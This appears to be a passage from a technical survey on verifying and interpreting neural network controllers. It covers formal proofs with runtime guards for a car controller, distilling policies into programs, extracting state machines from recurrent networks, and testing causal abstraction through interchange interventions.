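$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right)\left(vT + \frac{a}{2}T^2\right) < \text{distance to the obstacle}.$$

The last bracket is the distance covered before the next decision, and $a/b$ times that distance is the extra braking distance that the higher speed requires. The formula holds if the car does not stop before the next decision. If the obstacle is another car, the worst case is that it brakes as hard as it can from now on. The right-hand side then also includes the distance that car covers before stopping. If it is also travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², that distance is at least 10 metres, and accelerating with a gap of 20 metres becomes safe.

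### The proof in KeYmaera X

Prebet and colleagues built this condition into a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations for the cars' motion. In each pass through its main loop, the program assigns each car any acceleration within that car's limits. If the controlled car's acceleration fails the safety condition, the program overrides it, by braking if the other car is in front. Then both cars move.

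A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X shows that the cars never collide, however long the trip, if braking can still prevent a crash when the trip starts. The proof is by induction on passes through the control loop: if braking can prevent a crash before a pass, it still can afterwards.

The next step is to connect this program, $\mathsf{ctrl}_e$, to the network's three outputs, for braking, idling and accelerating. The researchers wrote a second controller, $\mathsf{ctrl}_{NN}$, which gives these three numbers, written together as $y$, arbitrary values, derives an acceleration from the largest, and checks that acceleration against the safety condition. If $M_e$ and $M_{NN}$ stand for the whole loop with one or the other controller in it, their lemma is

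$$K \to \big(M_{NN} \le (y := *;\ M_e)\big).$$

Here $K$ contains assumptions about the constants, for example that $T$ is positive, and $y := *$ assigns each of the three numbers an arbitrary value. The sign $\le$ means that the right side can reach every state that the left side can. The right side includes the assignment because $\mathsf{ctrl}_e$ does not have these variables.

The lemma places no conditions on the network, since the three numbers may take any values. It would hold just as well for a network with random parameters, because the check is what keeps the cars apart. KeYmaera X verified the two refinement proofs behind the lemma in about seven seconds, without using a trained network.

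A check in a hybrid program excludes runs that contain an unsafe action, but it doesn't correct the action. Similarly, a controller can satisfy ordinary refinement by having no step for an observation that is difficult to handle. A real car keeps operating after a failed check, so someone must either add a component that intervenes when the check fails or prove that the network's actions always pass it.

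A component that steps in can be a runtime monitor, which replaces an unsafe action with a fixed fallback (here, braking), or a shield, which selects the network's highest-ranked safe action. In both cases, the guarantee covers the network and the added component together.

For a proof about the network itself, Prebet and colleagues give a criterion that must hold for every input $x$:

$$\mathsf{inv}(x) \to \mathsf{mon}(x, g(x)).$$

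Here $g$ is the network, $\mathsf{inv}(x)$ means braking now would still prevent a crash, and $\mathsf{mon}(x, g(x))$ means the network's action passes the check. For example, at 10 metres per second and 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, braking still works, so the network's output for braking must be at least as large as its other two outputs. A network that meets the criterion needs no monitor or shield, as long as the surrounding software correctly turns its outputs into accelerations.

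Both networks the researchers trained failed. For the first, a verification tool took 3.6 hours to list nearly 15,000 input regions where the action was unsafe. In simulations started from these regions, the car crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every crash. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, each began in a state where a crash was avoidable, and the front car then braked hard. The network's car crashed in 99.6% of these runs. With a monitor or a shield, it never crashed, and the average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

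The second network is a better argument for proof over testing. Trained with frequent emergency braking by other cars, it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes when the front car braked hard.

These guarantees depend on the model matching the world, or in this case the simulator. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" only lowers a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond by speeding up to 15. The proof did not apply until new networks were trained with a different set of actions. The simulator also moves cars in coarse time steps, which caused a few crashes even when the car braked as the theorem requires. These crashes disappeared with finer steps.

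### Programs that imitate the network

An older approach avoids verifying the network by replacing it. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that acts like it. A person supplies a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves the numbers and conditions open. The search minimises

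$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert,$$

the total difference between the program $e$ and the network $e_N$ over a set $H$ of recorded sensor histories. An imperfect program soon gets into situations that the network never meets, such as heading for a wall. The method therefore lets the program drive, records what happens, and adds those histories to $H$ together with what the network would have done.

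One program found in this way controls acceleration using only two of 29 sensors, track position and engine speed. Lightly rewritten, it is:

`target := 0.44 if |track_position| < 0.001 else 0.40`
`error := target - engine_speed`
`accelerate := 3.97*error + 0.01*sum_of_last_5_errors + 48.79*drop_in_engine_speed`

Verma and colleagues proved, among other things, that this program never changes its acceleration by more than 0.49 between two steps if the engine speed has been nearly constant. The proof does not apply to the network, which drives quite differently. On the easier of two tracks, the network finished a lap in 54 seconds and the program in just under 62. On the harder one, the network took 1:50 and the program 2:39. The program steered much more smoothly, and it completed all four tracks that neither was trained on, while the network crashed on every one. The program may be the better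 driver, but a small $d$ on recorded histories is not evidence of refinement.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a learned policy. It gives more weight to situations where the worst available action would lead to a much worse outcome, so the tree's limited branches are concentrated where mistakes matter most.

The performance lost by replacing a trained network with a simpler policy depends on the task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks, including linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks. On classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the small policies almost always earned as much reward as the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average.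 Some solved Pong, where the state consists of 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, where it consists of 180.

Turning a policy into a program doesn't necessarily make it readable. Kohler and colleagues wrote every policy as plain Python and used its running time and length to estimate how hard it would be for a person to work through. Trees ran faster than small networks, but a small network could be shorter than a tree.

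### Guards built from verified programs

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) state in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a safety proof for a program that imitates a network does not carry over to the network. They therefore keep the network in control and use the program as a guard.

For a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, their method finds a one-line program that returns −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. It then looks for a region of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the pendulum never leaves while the program is in control. A polynomial inequality defines the region, so a solver can prove that the region has these properties. If no region covers all the starting states, the method finds a program for some of them, then another for those left over, and joins the programs with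 `if` statements. A stricter limit on the pendulum's angle required three branches.

At every step, the guard uses the equations of motion to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state lies inside the region, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the program's action replaces it. The guarantee covers the network and the program together, and neither has to be both safe and efficient on its own.

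In a version of the pendulum task with tighter limits than the network had trained for, the network alone exceeded the limits in 41 of 1,000 runs. With the guard, it never exceeded them, and the guard overrode only 414 of five million decisions. Across 15 benchmark tasks, eight of the unguarded networks failed at least once, and the guards prevented every failure. The guarded network also reached a steady state faster than the program alone on all 15 tasks. On one cart-and-pole task, it took an average of 681 steps, compared with 1,913 for the program.

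The guard can add much more running time if the network is poor. On an 18-variable oscillator, the network failed in 371 of 1,000 runs, and the guard intervened 93,703 times and added 21% to the running time. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. The guarantee also depends on the equations used for prediction, so a change in the physical system requires a new guard. Building one is often faster than training a new network, though. When the researchers lengthened the pole in the cart-and-pole task, building a new guard took 239 seconds, while training a network of the size they used there took at least 1,500.

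The method of Kresse and colleagues repairs a faulty controller instead of leaving it unchanged and adding a guard. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier computes a set that contains every state the system might reach. If the set includes unsafe states, the method searches for a different action just before the failure. If no action helps there, it goes back one step and searches again. A successful repair changes the actions only in particular cells, and the guarantee then covers the repaired controller without a guard.

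### Checking a temporal property directly

The car proof first derives a rule for single actions and then compares the controller with that rule. A model checker can instead check a property of whole runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, the usual language for such properties, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A model checker explores every possible run of a finite model and either confirms the property or finds a run that violates it.

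If the environment involves chance, verification gives a probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applied this to small networks whose weights were written directly as lists of numbers by two large language models, without any training of the networks. The origin of the weights does not affect the result. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network in each reachable state to get an action, adds the states that may follow, and computes the probability that the property holds in the resulting system.

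The experiments covered three environments and two language models, with three runs of each combination. In all 18 runs, the first network that the language model wrote reached the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve. In Frozen Lake, where a figure on slippery ice must avoid holes, even the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822.

A harder requirement concerned a taxi that must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

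$$P_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\mathit{passenger} \land \mathit{fuel} < 4)\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{jobs\_done} = 2\big).$$

$\mathsf{U}$ stands for "until", and $P_{\ge 1}$ requires the condition to hold with probability 1. In one run, the first network met the requirement, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to make the network's choices match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of states with an optimal choice to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After one more round of editing, this time with feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

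The share of optimal actions counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits, but a single wrong action on its route can break the requirement. This is also a good reason to distrust high agreement rates for programs that imitate a policy.

The guarantee covers the network together with one added rule. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, the tool substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Anyone who deploys the network without this rule is using a different policy. The guarantee also applies only within the finite model, and the largest model in the study has 16,496 states.

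### Safety without an explanation

None of these methods explains how a network chooses its actions. A lemma that holds for any outputs doesn't show how the network produces them, and a program that imitates the network explains only its own behavior. But safety may not require an explanation, because a guard works just as well around a network that nobody can interpret, and it still works after someone retrains the network.

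Even finding the cause of a failure doesn't always require examining the network's internals. Prebet and colleagues attribute their first network's late braking to its training, in which the simulated cars in front rarely braked hard and the network's own car always had full braking power, although the specification allows for less.

For collision avoidance, this reply seems right to the extent that the model of the cars' motion is accurate. It is weaker where nobody can write the specification. Manganaris and colleagues point out that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous until someone chooses a formal model and states the requirement in it. An inequality and a few equations of motion are enough for two cars in one lane, but many tasks have no such short statement.

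A guarantee for one model also doesn't cover what the network will do in a slightly different one. Gross took six taxi networks that complete two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on a version with three jobs. Four of them completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. A network that follows a general rule, such as refuelling when necessary and then fetching the next passenger, would carry on to the third job, while one whose rule depends on the number of jobs done might not. All six had the same two-job guarantee because a run in that model ends before this difference can appear. An account of what each network computes could have shown the difference in advance, whereas model checking showed it only after Gross thought to check a third job.

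## Extracting a state machine from a recurrent network

To extract a finite state machine from a recurrent network, researchers record many of its hidden states, group those that seem to play the same role, and treat each group as one state of the machine. Unlike a program fitted to the network's actions, this machine can show which differences between situations the network represents internally.

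### From regions to a machine

Divide the space of hidden states into finitely many regions, and let $p(h)$ be the region that contains $h$. The machine has one state for each region. With $f$ for the network's update and $g$ for its output, $p$ gives a simulation from the network to the machine if any two reachable hidden states $h$ and $h'$ in the same region satisfy, for every input $x$,

$$g(h) = g(h'), \qquad p(f(h,x)) = p(f(h',x)).$$

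In other words, hidden states in the same region must give the same output and move to the same next region.

Network B, which stored the lamp's state as a point making quarter turns, has four reachable hidden states. Dividing each coordinate's range, from −1 to 1, into three equal intervals gives nine regions, and each of the four points lies in a different one. The extracted machine therefore has four states in a ring. A standard minimisation algorithm merges states that give the same outputs for every future input sequence, which leaves the two-state lamp program.

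The condition applies to every reachable hidden state, and a real network may have infinitely many. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles used a shortcut, which Weiss and colleagues summarise. The search starts in the region containing the initial state. For each region it reaches, it applies every input to the first hidden state found there and records the region containing the resulting state. The machine is complete when the search finds no new regions. The first hidden state found in a region therefore determines the output and transitions of the whole region.

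This shortcut can produce a correct machine from an incorrect map. Suppose network B has only two regions, one for points whose second coordinate is above ½ and one for all other points. The search starts at (1, 0), moves to (0, 1) in the upper region, and then reaches (−1, 0), which is back in the first region, so it stops. The resulting machine alternates between "off" and "on" with each press, like the lamp program. But the map is wrong because it puts (0, −1) in the same region as (1, 0), although the network shows "on" at (0, −1) and "off" at (1, 0). The search never tried a third press, so it would also have missed a fault there.

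### Clustering hidden states

Omlin and Giles divide the range of each hidden value into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^n$ regions for $n$ hidden values. They demonstrated the method on networks with eight hidden values. With 50, even $q = 2$ gives $2^{50}$ regions. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own networks, it did not complete a machine within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished machines often had over 60,000 states, although the tasks needed no more than ten.

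Clustering places the regions where the hidden states actually lie. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, use the following steps for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the recorded states into $k$ groups with an algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ movable centres.
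3. For each group and symbol, record which group the network moves to.
4. Decide by majority vote whether each group accepts or rejects.
5. Minimise the resulting machine.

If the groups satisfied the simulation condition, every vote would be unanimous. A split vote means that a group contains hidden states with different outputs.

The number of groups is fixed before extraction starts, and the method cannot detect when a group is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 groups on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The best machines were almost correct for strings with up to three levels of nesting, but they also accepted some unbalanced strings. For the email network described earlier, clustering produced a machine that rejected every string.

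### Learning from queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues divide a region only when they have evidence that it is too large. Their method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown finite machine from a "teacher", which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the unknown machine accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, requests a string on which it fails.

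When the teacher is a trained network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings, so the method approximates them by comparing the proposed machine with a second one built from regions of the network's hidden states.

Network B shows how this works if "on" counts as accepting. The display is off before any input, and one press turns it on, so L\* needs at least two states. Trying one more input after each of these reveals no further differences, so L\* proposes the two-state lamp machine. The equivalence check then goes as follows:

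1. At first, the whole plane is one region. The start point (1, 0) pairs this region with the machine's "off" state. A press leads to (0, 1), which is in the same region, but takes the machine to "on". One region now has two partners, which is a conflict.
2. The network itself shows "off" before the press and "on" after it, as the machine predicts, so the region is at fault. The first split cuts halfway between the two points in the coordinates where they differ most. Here that means cutting both coordinates at ½, which gives four regions.
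3. The search starts again. The second press leads to (−1, 0) and the third to (0, −1). These two points share a region but need different partners. The network again confirms the machine's predictions, so the method fits a boundary between the two points and splits the region.
4. On the third search, the fourth press leads back to (1, 0), and every region has a single partner. The method accepts the lamp machine.

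The same reasoning resolves any conflict. Suppose strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine. L\* proposes only minimal machines, so some continuation $s$ distinguishes these two states, and the proposed machine gives different answers for $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. The machine built from regions gives the same answer for both, so at least one of the machines must disagree with the network. Running the network on both strings shows which. If the proposed machine is wrong on either string, L\* receives that string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If it matches the network on both, the hidden states after $w_1$ and $w_2$ belong in different regions, so their shared region must be split. After the first, coarser split, each split adds exactly one region.

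Every counterexample found this way is a string on which the machine and the network give different outputs, so the method never adds a state without evidence from the network. The method is still unsound, meaning that it can report a relation that doesn't hold. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that either matches the network. When a second hidden state lands in a region the search has already explored, the search checks its output and the machine state paired with it but doesn't continue from it. The search could therefore miss the fault in a lamp network that jams after a thousand presses. If the count of presses is a small enough part of the hidden state, the state after two presses falls in the same region as the start, and the search goes no further.

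The method converged on exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 extractions from networks trained on small random languages, with a limit of 30 seconds per extraction. In one other case, it accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly. The researchers suggest making the first split finer when sampling shows that a machine is too simple.

No finite machine can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because that requires unlimited memory. For the two networks trained on this task, L\* proposed machines that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. In 400 seconds, the method reached depth 8 for both networks, while random sampling reached depths of 2 and 3 in the same time. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

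### Stability across training runs

Dave and colleagues compared clustering with L\* on a much larger scale. They trained four types of recurrent network, with several hidden sizes and ten random seeds each, on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages that need at most five states, and on several languages of balanced brackets. From each network they extracted five state machines by clustering and one with L\*. Their methods section reports 3,200 networks and 16,000 clustering machines, but the abstract reports 3,600 and 18,000. The abstract's totals match the design if all four bracket languages are included.

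On the Tomita grammars, L\* and clustering extracted about equally accurate machines from fully trained networks, but the machines differed greatly in size. Four states are enough for the fifth grammar, yet L\* produced more than 200 for some seeds. Clustering usually produced fewer than ten. The comparison also included networks whose training was stopped early, once their accuracy passed 85%. For two of the grammars, L\* failed to extract valid machines from these networks when they were LSTMs or GRUs, two common network types, while clustering still gave fairly stable results.

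Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method. Their results support this for finding the grammar behind the training data, but they are weaker evidence about which machine describes the network, because the accuracy scores appear to measure agreement with the grammar rather than the network. A half-trained network makes mistakes, and a faithful machine has to reproduce them, which may take many states. A machine with only four states may match the grammar more closely than the network does. The selection procedure favours such machines because it keeps whichever of the five does best on validation data.

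This objection doesn't explain the results on brackets. GRU networks reached nearly 100% accuracy there, so a machine that failed on the grammar also failed to describe the network. The L\* machines extracted from LSTM and GRU networks often scored below 50%, worse than guessing. The researchers noticed that L\* depended heavily on the first counterexamples it received.

### Policies that play games

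A policy that plays a video game receives images instead of the few symbols a string recogniser reads, so Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, make both the observations and the memory discrete. They train a small network to compress each recorded hidden state into a list of values, each −1, 0 or 1, and then to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. A second such network does the same for features of the image. They insert both networks into the policy, so that all information must pass through the discrete lists. If the score drops, they train the combined network further to match the original policy's action probabilities.

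The result is a Moore machine network, named after the Moore machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends only on its current state. The researchers run the network, record every transition in a table, and minimise the table. On artificial tasks with known solutions, the procedure found the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 settings. On Atari's *Pong*, it reduced 373 states to three and kept the perfect score of 21.

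In *Breakout*, however, the original policy scored 773 and the best discrete version scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press a button to continue, and the discrete version never did. This situation is rare in the recorded data, so the compression did not preserve the original policy's response to it. The extracted machine describes the discrete version, so it does not describe the original policy where the two play differently.

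Minimisation can mislead even when the score is perfect. Every state in the small *Pong* machine responds to an observation in the same way, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacts to the current image and needs no memory. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) examined machines before minimisation and reached a very different conclusion. One *Pong* machine had 383 states and ran through a fixed sequence, with no decision points (states where the next state depends on the observation). After minimisation it had three states, all of them decision points.

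Minimisation created this apparent dependence on the screen. The large machine's state determined what came next, but once hundreds of these states had been merged into three, only the observation could. Such merging is easy because the game is deterministic, so most combinations of a state and an observation never occur and their entries in the table stay blank. Koul and colleagues used a minimisation algorithm designed for tables with blanks, which can merge two states unless a recorded entry prevents it. Both machines fit the recorded games, but they can differ on combinations that never came up.

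Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the remaining decision points mattered. They removed branches one at a time, redirected the machine to the most common branch, and kept the change if the score didn't drop. For all seven Atari games they studied, this left a fixed sequence of moves that didn't depend on the screen, with no loss of score. In another *Pong* machine, one decision had depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Because a pruned machine is a different policy from the original, the test shows that the game didn't require these branches but doesn't establish whether the network had them.

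In environments that involved chance, some observations did matter. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, pruning left two decision points, and the machine switched between pushing left and right mainly according to how the pole was moving. When the task was landing a spacecraft, 184 decision points remained in one machine and 230 in another, too many for a concise description. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states, so there was no compact machine to read.

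### From numbered states to Python

A list of numbered states also becomes unreadable when a network tracks several things at once. Ten independent yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 states, and the Sokoban policy described earlier tracks far more than ten things. A readable program requires breaking the states down into variables.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automatically extracts state machines from small recurrent networks. It first looks for the smallest network that learns a task with 100% accuracy, then simplifies the network's weights and clusters its hidden states. If the clusters form a regular grid, even a skewed one, MIPS gives them whole-number coordinates. For example, subtracting 0.2 from the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 and dividing by 1.5 gives the values 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the number of clusters is a power of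 two, they may stand for combinations of bits, so MIPS tries every assignment of bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Finally, it writes the network's update and output as tables and searches for short formulas that reproduce them.

One network learned to add two binary numbers, which it received one pair of bits at a time. Its hidden states formed four clusters, and MIPS turned them into two variables. With clearer names, and $s$ and $t$ for the incoming bits, each step of the program is:

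`out := carry XOR s XOR t`
`carry := 1 if carry + s + t > 1 else 0`

The program that MIPS derived from the network performs ordinary binary addition with carrying. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program verification tool, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't show that the network does too, because MIPS derived the program from a finite sample of hidden states.

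The variables depend on the choice of coordinates. For a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program that is hard to understand, full of constants such as 190 and 483. With that step, it produced an easily understood program for the same network, in which five variables pass the numbers along and one line adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples alone, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on the other 30 because it could not extract a correct program from the network. Sometimes noise put a few wrong numbers into the table, and no short formula fitted. In tasks that asked for the most frequent number so far, the networks stored information in continuous quantities rather than in the finite set of states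 that MIPS requires.

### How training merges states

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) investigated why a network trained only on short sequences would end up with finitely many states. They tracked the hidden states of a recurrent network as it learned parity, the lamp's task. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on every sequence of up to ten bits. After each pass through the data, they extracted a machine by treating hidden states within a small distance of each other as the same.

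Early in training, the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for every sequence, which amounts to memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged that every transition led back to an existing state, the error dropped for sequences of all lengths at the same time. The network then predicted correctly on sequences of up to 10,000 bits.

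Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two nearby hidden states should lead to the same outputs and one already does, moving the other closer to it also reduces the error. They model two such states in isolation and replace the rest of the network with smooth functions that training can adjust freely. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the states at the start, $E$ the average squared difference between their predicted outputs, $T$ the average squared difference between their correct outputs, and $N$ the number of continuations in the training data. With a constant $c$ for the relative learning speeds, the squared distance ends at

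$$\frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + cNT}, \qquad A = D - cN\frac{E}{D}.$$

If the two sequences ever require different outputs, $T$ is positive and the states stay apart. If they always require the same outputs, $T$ is zero, and the states merge exactly when $A$ is negative. More training data and a small initial distance both make merging more likely. With small initial weights, each state update shrinks distances, so the states for long sequences start close together and merge first.

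In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Accuracy on sequences of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100% when the training set became large enough or the initial weights small enough. Many states for short sequences never merged, so the final machine had far more than the two states needed for parity. Minimisation reduced it to the lamp program.

The researchers also argue that the learned machine must be correct at every length if the training data include all sequences whose length is at most the number of states in the task's own machine. This limit is too low, because a learned machine with extra states could still fail on longer sequences, like the lamp with the hidden counter.

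Transformers don't fit this picture as well, because their stored record of earlier inputs grows with the sequence, much like network C's list of presses. L\* could still use membership queries on a transformer, since these need only outputs, but the region-splitting check needs a recurrent state. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with remainders and counted its distinct internal states. Its hidden activations showed no clear merging, but the attention matrix, which determines how much each position draws on the others, first split into more states and then merged. It is still unclear how such merging could produce an algorithm, and researchers who want a program from a transformer usually translate its weights and components instead.

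## Testing a program's variables by intervening in the network

A state machine extracted from a network's hidden states can show that the network represents certain situations differently, but the network may never use the difference. The same limitation applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact, such as sentence length, from a layer's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a great deal of information in activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, stress that a successful probe does not guarantee that the information affects the network's behaviour.

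To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change part of the network's state during a run. The simplest change is ablation, which erases part of the state, as was done with the Sokoban policy's path channels. Ablation can show that a network uses something, but it reveals little about how. Replacing a value with a different meaningful value is a more specific test, because a reference program then predicts a particular new output.

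### Causal abstraction defined

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms, which are functions that compute one variable's value from the values of others. Networks and programs both fit this description, with activations as the network's variables and named variables as the program's. If the system runs over time, each step has its own copy of the variables. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, it sets an activation to 0.7 or *lamp* to 1 regardless of the inputs, and the rest of the run continues with that value.

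Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the program, and let $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ be the values that all the network's variables take under intervention $i$. The definition needs an abstraction map $\tau$, from settings of the network's variables to settings of the program's, and an intervention map $\omega$, from interventions on the network to interventions on the program. The program is an exact transformation of the network if

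$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the program. The equation has the same form as the one for refinement mappings, with interventions in place of ordinary inputs.

In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added the requirement that each program variable correspond to a particular part of the network, which an exact transformation does not require. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) explains that a constructive abstraction matches each high-level variable with its own subset of the low-level ones. In one example with 100 voters and two campaign advertisements, a simpler model can group the voters who respond to the advertisements in the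 same way.

In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for networks, a constructive abstraction has these ingredients:

1. Each program variable $X$ gets a set $\Pi_X$ of network variables. The sets do not overlap, and network variables left over correspond to nothing.
2. For each $X$, a function $\pi_X$ turns values of the network variables in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. It may be undefined for some values, but it must be able to produce every value of $X$.
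3. These functions together determine $\tau$ and $\omega$. Setting the variables in $\Pi_X$ to some values corresponds to setting $X$ to the value that $\pi_X$ gives for them.

The program is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation holds for the resulting $\tau$ and $\omega$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The task, hierarchical equality, is to answer "yes" when two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. The program has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and its last line compares the two. In a network that they built by hand, two activations in the first hidden layer are equal exactly when the first pair matches, and two others are equal exactly when the second pair matches. The four activations in the next layer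 correspond to no variable. For a similar network with three possible shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked every case by computer: 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of an input with one variable's value from another input, and 531,441 combinations in which both variables receive values from other inputs.

A simulation relation only has to hold for states that the network and program reach together in ordinary runs. A constructive abstraction also has to hold when one part of the network carries a value from a different run. The definition concerns interventions that use values the network actually produces, as Geiger, Harding and Icard note, but two such values may never occur together in any ordinary run.

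### Swapping values between runs

An interchange intervention takes its new value from another run of the same network. The run being changed is the base, and the one that supplies the value is the source. In network A, which stored the lamp as +1 for "off" and −1 for "on", the test goes like this:

1. Run the network with one press as the source. Its hidden state is −1.
2. Run it without a press as the base. Its hidden state is +1.
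3. Overwrite the base's +1 with −1 and let the run continue.
4. Make the same exchange in the program, which changes *lamp* from 0 to 1.

The program now predicts "on", and network A shows "on". If a press follows, both turn off.

Network A passes because its hidden state is its only memory, so overwriting that state replaces the base's history with the source's. Any network with the right outputs passes this version of the test, including network C, although nothing in its list of presses acts as *lamp*. The test becomes informative when it changes only part of the network's memory.

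Network D computes the exclusive or of three bits correctly, but its first layer holds *a* and *b* XOR *c*, whereas the program's first line computes `t := a XOR b`. Suppose the network's second number is taken to be *t*. Take (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0) as the source. In the source, *t* is 1, so the program predicts that the output will change to 1. The network's second number is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and the output stays 0. Over all 64 combinations of base and source, the prediction is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. Swapping the first number, or both, gives the same accuracy. The program and the network agree on every ordinary input, so only the interventions reveal that their intermediate steps differ.

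Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues identify the general fault. If two inputs produce the same activations but the program assigns them different values, no abstraction holds for that choice of parts. This happens in network D's first layer.

### A swap that leaves the usual states

Network B stores the lamp's state as a point that moves in quarter turns around the origin, with (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for "off" and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for "on". The first coordinate is 0 when the lamp is on and ±1 when it is off, so a probe on that coordinate would score 100%, and a researcher might conclude that the network stores *lamp* there.

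To test this, we use (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, and replace only the base's first coordinate with the source's. This gives (0, 0), a point the network never visits in an ordinary run. The program predicts "on", but network B shows "off" because it shows "on" only if the second coordinate is larger than the first in absolute value. Each press is a quarter turn about the origin, which leaves (0, 0) in place, so the lamp stays off after every later press.

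The opposite swap, from an "off" state into an "on" state, also gives a point that the network never reaches, such as (1, 1). The table shows the display right after the swap and after one more press.

| Base | Source | New state | Program predicts | Network B shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (±1, 0) | off, then on | off, then on |
| off | on | (0, 0) | on, then off | off, then off |
| on | off | (±1, ±1) | off, then on | off, then off |
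| on | on | (0, ±1) | on, then off | on, then off |

Each row covers four of the 16 combinations of states. A test that checks only the immediate display gives a score of 75%, which could be mistaken for partial success. If the test also requires the display to be right after the next press, the score falls to 50%, and swaps succeed only where base and source already had the same value of *lamp*. The failure in the third row is harder to detect, because the swap seems to work until somebody presses the button.

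The failures are also hard to interpret. They could be evidence that the first coordinate isn't *lamp*, or only that network B behaves oddly in states it never normally reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this problem is widespread. If a network's usual states fill a disc of radius $r$, swapping one coordinate between two of them can produce a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. More generally, enough swaps will produce some states outside the usual range unless that range is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

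### Searching for the right coordinates

The exception for boxes suggests rotating the axes as a remedy. Rotating network B's coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $a+b$ and $a-b$, up to scale. The four points become the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and swapping a coordinate between two corners always gives another corner.

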